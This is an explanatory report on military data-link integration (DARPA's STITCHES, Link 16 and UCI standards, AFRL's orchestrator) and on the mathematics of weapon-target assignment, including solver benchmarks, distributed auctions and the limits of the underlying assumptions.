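By September 2016 DARPA had given a prototype to the Air Force, the Navy and the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded center at Carnegie Mellon University. The Navy was using it in an interoperability demonstration for its top admiral, and the institute was evaluating it for missile defense, according to Shaw.

Moving STITCHES into regular service raised a budgeting problem. The Pentagon usually pays for new technology through a formal acquisition program that develops and buys a product. STITCHES already worked to a degree and mainly needed people to write links and specify combinations. Army Times' *Path for DARPA tech to become part of military's JADC2 enterprise still* (2021) counted STITCHES as a recent success and quoted Tim Grayson, then head of DARPA's Strategic Technology Office, as saying that for such tools the services would be "buying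 bodies."

An Air Force exercise in July 2021 marked STITCHES's move from a DARPA project to an Air Force program and fielded system, Defense Daily reported. The toolchain went to the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing, a unit activated a month earlier at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida to work on electronic warfare, the use of radio and radar signals to detect, deceive or jam an enemy. The wing set up a help-desk team for other organizations with integration problems. Its commander, Col. William Young, said the direct transfer might be a way to "cheat the valley of death," the gap in which many research prototypes are abandoned for lack of a buyer. Reilly (2021), in *STITCHES transition to 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing may show 'way to cheat*, reported a goal of initial operational capability by summer 2022.

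The wing tested it in Project 212, which began in the fall of 2021. On June 28, 2022, the team held a flight demonstration at Davis-Monthan Air Force Base in Arizona with an EC-130H Compass Call, an aircraft that jams enemy communications, according to the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing (2022). STITCHES gave users access to electronic warfare applications, and a cloud service distributed mission data files known as Missionware. Young compared the result to running Android apps on an iPhone, Inside Defense reported.

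Carkhuff wrote in *350th Spectrum Warfare Wing and Partners Demonstrate New EMS Capabilities* that the flight confirmed the ability to generate new effects, and quoted the team's leader as saying the team had created a new capability without changing the original systems. The Air Force did not describe the effects, say how long the team took to build the connections, or report any test against a hostile radar. The flight is evidence that the toolchain can connect applications to an existing aircraft, but it provides little evidence about whether the toolchain can connect a sensor to a weapon fast enough to be useful in combat.

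Another early project came closer to that. The team linked a radar warning receiver, a software-defined radio and an air-launched munition so the munition could receive updates in flight. The consultancy Deloitte, which interviewed the team's leader and Young two days after the Arizona flight, called this the first use of STITCHES in an operational setting. It also noted that the toolchain had skipped the usual lengthy testing. Deloitte did not name the munition or report how well the updates worked.

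Funding for the budget line that supports the team began at $15 million in fiscal 2022 and was $13.6 million in 2025. The Air Force requested $60.1 million for 2026, according to HigherGov's *Electromagnetic Warfare Int Reprog (EWIR)*. That request also covers two new projects on sensing and spectrum warfare, so much of the increase may be unrelated to STITCHES. The team was still at the 350th as of June 2025. Its goals for 2026 included new kill chains for the Indo-Pacific and European commands, training for other units, a better user interface, and more automated verification of the translators it generates.

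## Common standards compared with automatic translation

STITCHES is one way to connect systems with incompatible message formats. The older way is to use a common standard. Engineers agree on a single format, and each system either uses it or converts its own messages to and from it. The US armed services use both approaches.

### Counting the translators

Suppose 20 systems, each with its own format, all need to exchange data. If engineers write a translator in each direction for every pair, they need 20 × 19 = 380. With a common standard they need 40, because each system has one translator into the standard and one out of it. With STITCHES, they link each new system in both directions to one system already in the graph. The first system has nothing to link to, so they need 19 × 2 = 38 translators, and software composes the other conversions from those.

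Fortunato used this comparison to argue that STITCHES needs about as few translators as a standard, while letting engineers add new messages as easily as if they handled each pair separately. But the comparison doesn't account for how many translators each message goes through. With a standard, the maximum is two. If engineers using STITCHES link each new system to the most recent arrival, the 20 systems form a line, and a message goes through seven translators on average and 19 from one end to the other. They could shorten the paths by linking every new system to the same one, but that system's format would then effectively be the common standard.

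A faulty translator can also affect more conversions when systems are linked in a line than when they share a common standard. A faulty translator from one system into a common standard spoils that system's messages to the 19 others. A faulty translator in the middle of the line spoils everything that the ten systems on one side send to the ten on the other, which is 100 of the 380 conversions.

| Arrangement of 20 systems | One-way translators | Added for a 21st system | Longest path | Conversions that one fault can spoil |
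|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair separately | 380 | 40 | 1 step | 1 |
| Common standard | 40 | 2 | 2 steps | 19 |
| Each new system linked to one other | 38 | 2 | Up to 19 steps | Up to 100 |

The figure of 40 is a maximum. A system built to use the standard needs no translator, so if half of the 20 systems were built that way, 20 translators would be enough.

### What Link 16 fixes

Link 16 shows how much a standard has to specify. The Pentagon's MIL-STD-6016 defines its messages, known as the J-series. According to Northrop Grumman's *Understanding Voice and Data Link Networking* (2014), each message type has a five-bit label and a three-bit sublabel, allowing 32 × 8 = 256 types, not all of them in use. J3.2 reports an aircraft's track, J12.0 assigns a mission, and J13.2 reports an aircraft's fuel and weapons. The standard also sets the number of bits in each field of a message and lists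 what each bit pattern means.

It also sets rules for sending and receiving each message. A fighter that gets a J12.0 mission assignment, for example, acknowledges it through a set procedure. Some messages have similar meanings. J10.6 reports to other units that a friendly aircraft is paired with a target, while J10.2 gives the status of an actual engagement. If a translator turned "paired" into "engaged", the message would still be valid, but a commander might conclude that the target was already under attack.

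The standard lets countries and services define the J28, J29 and J30 messages for themselves. Services have also used the shared parts differently. Link 16 divides its transmission time among groups with different functions, and a unit joins only the groups it needs. The Air Land Sea Application Center's *Introduction to Tactical Digital Information Link J and Quick Reference Guide* (2000), a manual for all four services, records that the Navy used one group to report the positions of units on older data links, while the Air Force and Marine Corps used another.

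### Open Mission Systems and the Universal Command and Control Interface

The Air Force has two newer standards. Open Mission Systems (OMS) defines how sensors and software connect to an aircraft's mission computer, so that the Air Force can replace one part without rebuilding the rest. The Universal Command and Control Interface (UCI) defines messages for giving tasks to aircraft and their equipment and for reporting back. *Mission Systems ASE Architecture Review Board* (Liu and Noble, 2026) lists more than 20 platforms and programs adopting UCI, including the B-21 bomber, the F-35 and the MQ-9 drone.

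Adopting UCI has not made these aircraft compatible. Liu, an Air Force colonel, and Noble, the chief engineer of the group that maintains these standards, write that UCI lacks a common implementation. Programs add their own extensions and then need translators to exchange messages, which the standard was meant to make unnecessary.

Their remedy, UCI 3.0, was still in development in June 2026. Everyone would share a core set of messages for directing missions, and the rest would go into separate "Warfighter Profiles." A smaller core should be easier to agree on, but two aircraft that share only the core would still need a translator for any other messages.

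### Years of agreement and a legal requirement

Work on Link 16 began in the 1970s, and US forces first used it operationally in the mid-to-late 1980s. The first terminals used an interim message format that, according to Northrop Grumman, is not fully compatible with modern Link 16. In 2000 the Air Land Sea Application Center called the fielding of Link 16 "immature and incomplete." In 2014 Northrop Grumman expected the number of equipped platforms to approach 5,000 in 2015.

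Engineers did revise the standard in the meantime. The 2014 message list includes types for sending images, reporting the weather over a target and giving directives to weapons, none of which appear in the 2000 manual. Fortunato complained that such changes take "tremendous effort," and that a format meant to work for everyone is not the best for any particular use.

Congress nonetheless requires weapon programs by law to use a modular open systems approach "to the maximum extent practicable." This means designing a system so that its parts connect through defined interfaces and can be replaced separately. In GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2025), 14 of the 20 programs reviewed reported doing this to at least some extent, while others cited the added cost and time of the design work as reasons not to. The Pentagon had not analyzed whether the long-term savings would outweigh those costs.

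GAO also found that the Pentagon does not consistently coordinate these design decisions across programs. For kill webs, this coordination matters more than the number of compliant programs, because a radar and a missile launcher can each have an open, well-documented interface and still be unable to exchange messages if the two interfaces differ.

The requirement changed with the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act, which President Trump signed on December 18, 2025, according to Greenberg Traurig's *A Comprehensive Review Of The Fiscal Year 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. Section 1832 now calls for non-proprietary, machine-readable interfaces, War on the Rocks reported. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *FY2026 NDAA Executive Summary* says the committee's own version of the bill makes the change "without specifying consensus-based standards." That brings the law closer to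 the thinking behind STITCHES. Programs can use different formats as long as they describe them in a form that software can process.

### A valid message with the wrong meaning

A description of a format may still leave out what a value means. Track quality, for example, is a numerical rating of how reliable a reported position is. In Link 16 it runs from 0 to 15, and MIL-STD-6016 assigns a range of accuracy to each value, with 15 meaning accurate to better than 50 feet. On the older Link 11 the highest value is 7, and according to the Air Land Sea Application Center each platform defines for itself what a 7 means.

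Suppose a ship on Link 11 reports an aircraft with a quality of 7, which the ship's designers used for any position accurate to within half a nautical mile. If the engineer who wrote the translator to Link 16 matched the top of the Link 11 scale, 7, to the top of the Link 16 scale, 15, the translator sends 15. Every receiver then treats the position as accurate to within 50 feet, when the real error may be about 60 times that. Neither a compiler nor a monitor that checks ranges will stop the message, because it has the right number of bits and a permitted value. Software that pairs weapons with targets could then pick a missile that needs far more accurate data than the ship has.

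Copying the 7 across unchanged is no safer, because a 7 in Link 16 has its own defined accuracy, which this ship may not meet. A single formula cannot solve the problem either, because a 7 may mean 200 yards on the next ship. The engineer needs a separate table for each type of platform. Without these tables, the translator can send a low value every time, but receivers may then ignore a track that was good enough to use.

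Translating from Link 16 to Link 11 permanently loses detail. Link 16 has 16 values and Link 11 has eight, so some Link 16 values must share a Link 11 value, and a second translator cannot recover the original from the Link 11 message.

Some Navy ships had this problem in 2000 because their combat systems still used the older message formats, and a processor on board translated Link 16 messages into them. According to the Air Land Sea Application Center's manual, the crews lost the additional content of Link 16 messages, their more accurate alignment of positions, and any way to see which link a message had come from. If operators had known the link, they could have treated tracks from the less precise one with more caution. *Common Message Sets Across Data Links* (Garza, Gallup and MacKinnon, 2022), a Naval Postgraduate School project, started from the same concern that a track moved off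 its original link may lose most of its properties and no longer be good enough for using a weapon.

Systems that share a standard can still produce conflicting results. In the 1990s, CNA, a research organization that works for the Navy, helped establish a common method for deciding whether two tracks are the same aircraft. Nearly all US and allied weapon systems now use it. About a decade after that work, differing interpretations of the method helped cause new problems with the shared air picture, and the Navy set up a team to improve the rules.

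### Arguments for each approach

The best argument for a standard is still that it gives the same data the same meaning for everyone. MIL-STD-6016 defines a track quality of 15 as an accuracy of 50 feet, so an engineer who sends a 15 for a less accurate track has made an error that others can identify. Link 11 doesn't fix the meaning of its values this way, so there is no shared definition to check them against. Extensions and loose interpretations weaken this advantage, as UCI's history shows, but they don't remove it.

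A standard also gives testers one specification to check every system against. Checking 20 systems this way takes 20 sets of tests, while checking every pair takes 190. In a communications project called DLOS, five vendors had passed 9, 10, 13, 13 and 14 of the 14 conformance tests in the first set, according to Liu and Noble, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory was still verifying the perfect score. Buyers can see from such results where each product falls short, but the results do not prove that any two products work together, because two vendors can read an ambiguous rule differently and both pass.

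The security argument is more evenly balanced. With one format, reviewers can concentrate on one specification and the few programs that process it. If they miss a flaw, an attacker may be able to use it against all 20 systems. The varied code that STITCHES generates reduces that risk, but every new combination adds code that somebody has to approve.

The case for translation is strongest for old equipment, because its owners often cannot change it to follow a new standard. With a common standard, an old radar needs only two translators, but engineers still have to write both, and the standard may have no field for something the radar reports. With direct translation, engineers can send that information straight to a system that can use it.

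Translation should also make change faster, since an engineer can add a message to the graph without waiting for a committee. The evidence for this advantage is mixed, because standards can speed up change too. Liu and Noble estimate that the Universal Armament Interface, a standard for connecting weapons to aircraft, cuts the time to integrate a weapon from 7.5 years to 1.5 and saves about $22 million. Most of the saving comes from writing less software. The Air Force has also put a government-owned standard for autonomy software on several vendors' drones, according to ASDNews' *Air Force Validates Open Architecture, Expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft Ecosystem* (2026). Liu and Noble report that one of these drones, Anduril's YFQ-44, has switched between Anduril's own autonomy software and Shield AI's. An existing standard can therefore speed up changes that fit within it, but it helps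 much less with a sensor that produces a kind of data nobody foresaw.

All these figures for time saved come from people promoting the approach. Fortunato's figures of days and hours are a developer's estimates, and Liu and Noble do not name any aircraft or weapon on which the 7.5-year figure is based.

Fortunato argued that a "global" agreement only ever covers the group that made it, so somebody always needs a translator to communicate with systems outside the group. That seems right, and the many dialects of UCI support it. But one of Fortunato's diagrams shows a drawback of working without consensus. In it, a message reaches a fifth format through four transforms in a row. Whoever wrote each transform consulted the engineers on both sides of it, but nobody has agreed that the complete conversion from the first format to the fifth preserves what the sender meant.

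### The Air Force Research Laboratory's orchestrator

In May 2026 the Air Force tried a common interface in MASH, a two-week experiment with battle managers and AI tools, where agreement on an interface was easy to get. The software came from six companies and one military team. Each tool handled one or more of three jobs: deciding what could be done about a target, choosing what to do it with, and adding the support needed for a full plan. The output of each job was the input to the next.

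AFRL connected the tools through a program it calls an orchestrator. Col. John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force's ABMS team, says in Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that the orchestrator lets the companies exchange data, metadata and ontologies. An ontology here is a formal list of the kinds of things a program deals with and how they relate, such as aircraft, the weapons they carry and the targets those weapons suit. AFRL also set a common application programming interface, the list of requests one program can send to another. Operators saw the same screens whichever company's software was running.

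Suppose there are three competing tools for each of the three jobs, which allows 27 sequences. Linking the tools directly would take 18 connections, nine between the first and second jobs and nine between the second and third. With an orchestrator, each of the nine tools needs one connection, and the Air Force can replace any of them without changing the other eight.

The government owns the orchestrator. After a later experiment, AFRL's Kevin McFarland explained that this ownership reduces integration bottlenecks and that the service is "no longer locked into a single vendor's closed architecture" (Henley, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*). Connecting to the orchestrator does not seem to cost much. AFRL (2026) offered companies at most $36,000 each to take part in a two-week event in July, and their software had to work with the orchestrator. Companies hoping for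 larger contracts may have spent more.

The experiments took place under favorable conditions, with new software tools, a single customer setting the terms, and unclassified systems. Henley gives no figures for failed or misread exchanges. The orchestrator shows that a buyer can get competing companies to use one interface for planning tools, but it has not been used with a forty-year-old radar or an ally's data link.

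Commercial data platforms have a similar structure, but a company owns the shared model. Palantir, whose software underlies the Pentagon's Maven system, maps data from each source into a model that it also calls an ontology. Each source needs one connector to the model instead of one to every other source, so the number of connectors grows as it would with a common standard. A customer can start quickly because the company has already built the model and the tools around it, but leaving is harder because the customer's mappings and applications depend on that company's product. McFarland wanted to avoid this kind of dependence.

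### Translators written by language models

Language models could change the comparison by making translators easy to write. The main objection to translating between every pair of systems separately is the large number of translators required. If a model could write all 380 in an afternoon, each message would go straight from sender to receiver, with no intermediate format to drop information. Somebody would still have to check all 380 for the kind of silent error that Garza and Quadri's model made.

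Better models make fewer mistakes of that sort, but even a model that reads a ship's documents perfectly can only guess what a track quality of 7 means if the documents never state it. The model could flag the gap so that an engineer can ask the people who built the ship's software. Liu and Noble list "automatic message translation" among the next priorities for UCI, but don't say whether language models would do it.

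### Using both

The oldest way to combine common standards with automatic translation is to standardize the translators. NATO's *STANAG 5616 Volume 1* sets rules for forwarding data between Link 11 and Link 16, including requirements for translating the messages. MITRE's *Link 16 Interoperability* (2024) names an American counterpart, MIL-STD-6020. Two ships that follow the same rules should convert a message the same way, so other units can know in advance about any information the conversion will lose.

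A standard can also be one of the formats in a STITCHES graph. Fortunato's example of a radar, a tracker and a display includes an OMS radar message as a node alongside the companies' own formats. Systems that already use OMS connect at that node, and other systems can connect through it or bypass it.

This arrangement would also provide the second path that SRI International's method for comparing paths needs. The 38 translators that link 20 systems provide only one path between any two of them. If engineers also link every system to a standard message, which takes another 40 translators, every pair of systems has two paths with no translator in common. The total of 78 is still only about a fifth of the number needed to link every pair directly. But if the people who wrote the translators on both paths made the same wrong guess about what a ship's 7 means, the results will match and the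 error will go undetected.

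## Pairing sensors and weapons with targets as an optimization problem

Translation software can get a target's position to a missile battery, but somebody still has to decide whether the battery should fire at that target or another one. With 20 weapons and 20 targets, there are 20²⁰, or about 10²⁶, ways to assign each weapon a target. Operations researchers have studied this choice since the 1950s as the weapon-target assignment problem, where the goal is to minimize the expected total value of the targets that survive.

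### The formula

In the static version of the problem, the planner knows all the targets beforehand and all the weapons fire in a single round. The task is to

minimize Σⱼ Vⱼ ∏ᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

subject to Σⱼ xᵢⱼ ≤ 1 for every weapon *i*, where every xᵢⱼ is 0 or 1.

- Vⱼ is the value of target *j*, a number for how much the commander wants it destroyed.
- pᵢⱼ is the probability that weapon *i* destroys target *j* if someone fires it at that target.
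- xᵢⱼ is the decision. It is 1 if weapon *i* goes to target *j* and 0 if it does not.
- ∏ᵢ means multiplying over all the weapons, and Σⱼ means adding over all the targets.

Any number raised to the power 0 is 1, so weapons not assigned to the target don't affect the product. The product is the chance that every weapon sent to the target misses, which is the chance that the target survives. The constraint prevents the planner from using a weapon twice.

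The product makes the problem nonlinear. If two weapons each have an 80% chance of destroying a target worth 10, the first reduces the expected surviving value by 8, from 10 to 2, and the second reduces it by only 1.6, from 2 to 0.4. A linear formula would credit each weapon with 8, for a total of 16 against a target worth 10. A weapon's contribution depends on which targets the others are assigned to, so software can't score each pairing separately and add up the scores.

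Some versions of the problem are easy to solve. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Norkin, 2026) shows that the problem becomes linear if every target gets exactly one weapon. If all the weapons are identical, a planner can assign each one in turn to the target where it removes the most value. *On the problem of assigning multiple interceptors over multiple aerial threats* (Hong, 2026) proves that if the threats are identical too, the best single salvo spreads the interceptors as evenly as possible. With ten interceptors, ten threats and an 80% chance of success per shot, an even spread lets through two threats on average. If each interceptor picks a threat at random, an average of about 4.3 get through, because some threats attract several interceptors and others none. Pilots who have lost contact with each other can likewise double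 up on some threats and miss others.

### Two weapons and two targets

The general problem is harder because a weapon may be good against one target and poor against another. In this example, target 1 is worth 10 and target 2 is worth 8.

| Chance of success | Target 1 | Target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Weapon B | 0.8 | 0.1 |

A greedy method takes the single pairing that removes the most value, keeps it, and repeats with the weapons that remain. Here it first assigns weapon A to target 1, which removes 9. Weapon B can then remove only 0.8, either 0.8 × 1 from what is left of target 1 or 0.1 × 8 from target 2. The total surviving value is 8.2.

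| Assignment | Left of target 1 | Left of target 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both to target 1 | 0.2 | 8 | 8.2 |
| A to 1, B to 2 | 1 | 7.2 | 8.2 |
| B to 1, A to 2 | 2 | 1.6 | **3.6** |
| Both to target 2 | 10 | 1.44 | 11.44 |

The best overall assignment pairs weapon B with target 1 and weapon A with target 2, because B is useful only against target 1. This assignment excludes the best single pairing, which is A with target 1.

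The greedy method is guaranteed to destroy at least half as much expected value as the best assignment. In the example it destroys 9.8 out of a possible 14.4, or 68%. The guarantee comes from a 1978 result by Fisher and colleagues for problems with diminishing returns. *Submodular Maximization Under A Matroid Constraint* (2018) notes that in practice greedy methods do far better than this minimum and sometimes come close to the optimum.

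However, the guarantee covers the value destroyed, not the value that survives, which is what a ship's crew under missile attack would care about. For example, suppose two targets are worth 10 each. Weapon A is certain to destroy target 1 and has a 99% chance against target 2, while weapon B has a 99% chance against target 1 and none against target 2. The greedy method sends A to target 1, so B has no useful target and 10 survives. The best assignment sends A to target 2 and B to target 1, and on average only 0.2 survives. The greedy method destroys just over half of what was possible, which satisfies the guarantee, but it leaves 50 times as much surviving value as the best assignment.

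### What NP-completeness rules out

Alan Manne set out the problem in the journal *Operations Research* in 1958. He credited George Dantzig, a founder of linear programming, with the idea of using logarithms to avoid multiplying the decision variables' effects on a target's survival. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the logarithm of each target's survival probability is linear in the decisions. The only curves left in the formula are exponentials, which software can approximate with short straight lines. Researchers still use this method.

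In 1986 Lloyd and Witsenhausen proved that the problem is NP-complete. One can easily calculate how much value a given assignment leaves, but no known method finds the best assignment for every set of numbers in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Such a method would also solve a large class of other hard problems, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

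The proof concerns only the worst case as problems grow without limit. A problem with 400 weapons may still be solvable, realistic values may be easier to handle than the worst ones, and fast methods may come close to the optimum. For decades, though, exact methods also did poorly in practice. *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem* (Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues, 2003) reported that no existing exact method could solve even a problem with 20 weapons and 20 targets. The paper's own methods solved problems with 80 weapons and 80 targets exactly and came close to the optimum for 200 of each in a few seconds.

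The largest advance since then came from *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut* (Bertsimas and Paskov, 2025). Its method handled 10,000 targets and weapons on a laptop, and it found exact solutions in seconds to problems that used to take hours.

It does this by calculating the products in advance for sets of weapons that could go to each target together. In the two-weapon example, the expected remaining value of target 1 is 10 with no weapon, 1 with A, 2 with B and 0.2 with both. For target 2, the values are 8, 1.6, 7.2 and 1.44. Because these numbers are fixed, the software only has to choose one set for each target without using a weapon twice, which is an integer linear program.

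With 400 weapons, each target has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible sets of weapons, or about 10¹²⁰, which is too many to list. The software starts with a few sets and adds another only if it could improve the result. To judge this, it gives each weapon a price that reflects what the weapon could do against other targets. If the price is 6 for A and 1 for B, using A on target 1 yields a net value of 9 − 6 = 3, and using B yields 8 − 1 = 7. On target 2, A yields 6.4 − 6 = 0.4, and B yields a loss. Using both weapons on either target is worse than using the better one alone. The software can therefore choose for each target separately, and its choices, B for target 1 and A for target 2, make up the best assignment. (DARPA's ACK applies the idea of a market to requests for support.) If the solution uses fractions of a set, the software adds constraints and splits the problem into cases until the solution uses only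 whole sets.

### Run times and gaps

*On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems* (Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with two others on a desktop computer with an eight-core processor. One, from *A new exact algorithm for the Weapon-Target Assignment problem* (Lu and Chen, 2021), searches through the sets of weapons directly and skips those that cannot help. The other replaces the exponential curve with straight lines.

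| Method | Weapons | Targets | Time (seconds) | Excess over the best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch-price-and-cut | 400 | 400 | 0.54 | none |
| Lu and Chen's search | 400 | 400 | 2.25 | none |
| Straight-line approximation | 400 | 400 | 0.87 | 0.004% |
| Branch-price-and-cut | 5,000 | 5,000 | 22 | not given |
| Branch-price-and-cut | 7,500 | 5,000 | 1,169 | not given |
| Branch-price-and-cut | 10,000 | 10,000 | 184 | not given |

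On the 400-by-400 problem, branch-price-and-cut added only 418 sets of weapons to its starting collection. The straight-line method stayed within about 1.2% of the best result on every test when it had a good starting collection. With a cruder one, it left twice as much target value as the optimal solution on a problem with just five weapons and five targets.

The ratio of weapons to targets affects calculation time more than size alone. With 5,000 targets, going from 5,000 weapons to 7,500 made the calculation 54 times longer, because many more targets could receive several weapons. The software then took almost 20 minutes, which is far too long for air defense. But this battle was far larger than any in the experiments described so far. For a few hundred weapons, calculation time is no longer the obstacle.

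Learned methods therefore have little to improve on in the static problem. *A transformer-based reinforcement learning approach for scalable weapon target assignment* (2025) presents a model called ARFA, which outperformed selected exact and heuristic algorithms. No assignment can beat the optimum, so ARFA can outperform an exact algorithm only by running faster or by finding a better assignment within the time limit.

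In *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making*, Autenrieb and Ostermann (2025) of the German Aerospace Center used a general-purpose language model, GPT-4o mini, to assign interceptors to targets. In a simulation with ten of each, they sent the model the distances, closing speeds, threat levels and priorities at intervals and asked for an updated assignment. Each answer took one to two seconds. The interceptors stopped every target, and conventional algorithms did about as well.

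That is weak evidence that the model can solve the problem. The targets did not maneuver, and in the published algorithm the first assignment came from the Hungarian algorithm, a standard exact method for linear assignment. The model then had instructions to keep the previous assignment unless a change was clearly better, so a model that repeated its input might have done just as well. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4o mini, but an exact solver handles 400 weapons in half the time this model needed for ten. A language model may be more useful for taking in information that nobody has turned into numbers, such as a report that a target is probably a decoy.

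### Assigning weapons without a central computer

All these solvers need the full list of weapons and targets in one place. If jamming cuts the links, each unit may know only its own weapons and the targets it can see. Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues (2026) designed an auction for this situation in *Distributed Marginal Return*. Each unit calculates how much surviving value it could remove by moving one of its weapons to a new target and sends these figures to the others as bids. Every unit then accepts the highest bid, discards all other bids that involve the same weapon or target, and continues down the list. Bids that affect different targets cannot interfere with each other, so their benefits add up and the units can accept many at once.

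On 100 random problems with up to 30 targets, this auction gave better results than two older distributed methods after the same number of message exchanges. One of those methods allows only one weapon per target, which put it at a disadvantage. Mammadov and colleagues compared their auction with the optimum only on problems with two to five targets.

The auction can also get stuck on an assignment that isn't the best one. In the two-weapon example, the units would first accept A for target 1 and then B for target 2, which leaves a total of 8.2. Moving B to target 1 doesn't change the total, and moving A to target 2 raises it to 11.44. Reaching the better total of 3.6 requires making both moves together, but the units evaluate one weapon at a time. A central solver would find the better assignment immediately if the links to it were working.

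### Firing, looking and firing again

Crews with enough time can fire some weapons, see what survived and then fire the rest. For example, a crew might have three interceptors, each with an 80% chance of destroying its target, to use against two identical missiles. If the crew fires all three at once, two at one missile and one at the other, an average of 0.04 + 0.2 = 0.24 missiles survive. If it fires one at each missile and holds the third for a survivor, the average falls to 0.112.

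The best plan for several rounds is much harder to calculate. The standard approach, Bellman's equations, works backward from the last round and needs a solution for every set of targets that might remain. Twenty targets have about a million such sets, and 400 have about 10¹²⁰. Pytlak and colleagues used a shortcut called receding horizon control. The software plans all the remaining rounds but carries out only the next one, then checks which targets are left and plans again. The team simulated each case 200 times, with kill probabilities that changed from round to round in several different patterns.

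| Weapons | Targets | Value surviving after one salvo | Value surviving after three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 200 | 100 | 63 | 0 |
| 400 | 400 | 2,458 | 1,269–1,332 |
| 100 | 200 | 4,884 | 4,694–4,762 |
| 20 | 80 | 3,492 | 3,478–3,531 |

With equal numbers of weapons and targets, about 40 targets survived either way, but the survivors in the three-round version were the less valuable ones. With 20 weapons against 80 targets, looking first made no difference, because so many targets were untouched that a second shot at a survivor was seldom the best use of a weapon.

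The simulations assumed that no new targets appeared and that the defender always knew which ones had been destroyed. In a real engagement, smoke or debris can hide the result, and the crew won't fire again at a missile it has wrongly recorded as destroyed.

When even the kill probabilities are uncertain, simple rules still perform well. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback*, studied a defender who can fire a fixed number of interceptors each round. Spreading them evenly over the surviving threats is optimal if the threats are equally hard to hit. If they differ, and the number of interceptors per round keeps pace with the number of threats, an even spread takes at most a constant number of rounds longer than the best possible policy. In numerical tests, greedy rules that account for how hard each threat is to hit came close to the optimum, but they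 require good estimates of that difficulty.

### Adding the sensor and the data link

The basic formula gives a weapon a chance against a target without asking how the weapon knows where the target is. In a kill web, the track may come from another service's radar. The joint sensor-weapon-target problem therefore assigns combinations of three. One simple way to write it is to replace pᵢⱼ with

tₛⱼ × cₛᵢ × pᵢⱼ,

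where tₛⱼ is the chance that sensor *s* holds a good enough track of target *j*, cₛᵢ is the chance that its data reaches weapon *i* in usable form, and pᵢⱼ is now the chance of a kill if both of those succeed. With 20 of each, the software has 8,000 combinations to consider instead of 400 pairs.

The two weapons in the earlier example might depend on a radar and an infrared sensor for guidance, and each sensor can guide only one weapon at a time. The radar tracks either target with probability 0.9. The infrared sensor tracks target 2 with probability 0.9 but target 1 with probability only 0.5. If every sensor can send data to every weapon without fail, the best plan uses the radar to guide weapon B to target 1 and the infrared sensor to guide weapon A to target 2. Each attack succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the expected surviving value is 2.8 + 2.24 = 5.04.

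Now suppose nobody has built a translator between the infrared sensor and weapon A. The radar has to guide A, which leaves the infrared sensor to guide B. The best plan still sends A to target 2 and B to target 1, but B's chance of success drops to 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the surviving value rises to 8.24, more than 60% higher than before. The weapons and sensors haven't changed, so this increase is a rough measure of what the translator would be worth.

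MRBCH, one of several heuristics for the joint problem, builds up a plan from the sensor-weapon-target combinations that add the most value. According to Mammadov and colleagues, it requires instant knowledge of every sensor, weapon and target, and a network that connects all of them without delay. A heavily jammed force would lack both the knowledge and the network.

### What the formula takes as given

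An exact solver finds the best assignment for its inputs. In a real battle, errors in those inputs are likely to matter more than a calculated assignment falling 1% short of the best one.

Target values are judgments, and some come from other software. Pytlak and colleagues describe a threat-assessment step in which programs classify an aircraft and infer its intent from its trajectory, history and distance from the defended area. The exact values often matter little. In the original two-weapon example, the best assignment is the same for any value of target 2 between 2.25 and 400. Just below 2.25, however, both weapons go to target 1 and target 2 is not attacked. The person or program that sets the values therefore decides which side of such a threshold a target falls on.

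The choice of goal also matters. With two identical weapons that each have an 80% chance of destroying a target, and targets worth 10 and 1, the formula assigns both weapons to the first target. The expected surviving value is then 1.4, compared with 2.2 if each target gets one weapon. But only splitting the weapons can destroy both targets, with a 64% chance. For a ship that sinks if either missile gets through, splitting them is clearly better. Norkin includes versions that maximize the chance of destroying every target or set a minimum chance for particular ones, and also adds the cost of ammunition. Without that cost, the formula would use every weapon that has any chance of destroying a target, because an extra shot never improves a target's chance of survival.

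Kill probabilities usually come from stored data. *A Novel Two-Staged Decision Support based Threat Evaluation and Weapon Assignment Algorithm* (2009), for instance, takes them from linked libraries of threats and weapons. These figures may be wrong for a new type of missile or an enemy with a new jammer. If weapon B's real chance against target 1 is 0.3 instead of 0.8, the plan forecast to leave 3.6 would leave 8.6. The best plan for the true probability would leave 8.2, so the chosen plan is still close to the best even though the forecast is much too low. A commander who relied on that forecast might have sent a third weapon elsewhere.

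The formula also assumes that every target has been identified correctly. It has no term for the harm of destroying an airliner or a friendly aircraft. Lowering the value of a doubtful track does not solve this, because software with weapons to spare will still assign one to it. A planner could subtract a large penalty for a mistake, but someone would have to choose a numerical value for the lives of the people aboard. The alternative is to remove every unidentified object from the list before the calculation starts, which makes the result depend on how well people or other programs identify targets.

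Finally, multiplying the chances of a miss is correct only if the weapons fail independently, an assumption that Chen and colleagues and Norkin both state. Under this assumption, two weapons that each have an 80% chance of destroying a target will together destroy it 96% of the time. But if a jammer defeats both weapons in one engagement out of ten, and that accounts for half of each weapon's failures, the pair succeeds only about 89% of the time. The target is then nearly three times as likely to survive as the formula predicts. The formula also leaves out the benefit of sending two different kinds of missile, which are less likely to fail together.

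## How ACK turns support requests into a marketplace

An assignment solver needs a list of every weapon and a numerical value for every target. A computer can hold both for a single air defense battery. But nobody has the full list across the services, and an Army commander and a Navy commander may value the same aircraft very differently. Adapting Cross-Domain Kill-Webs (ACK), DARPA's decision aid, was meant to get around this problem by having units that need help ask for it and units that can help make offers.

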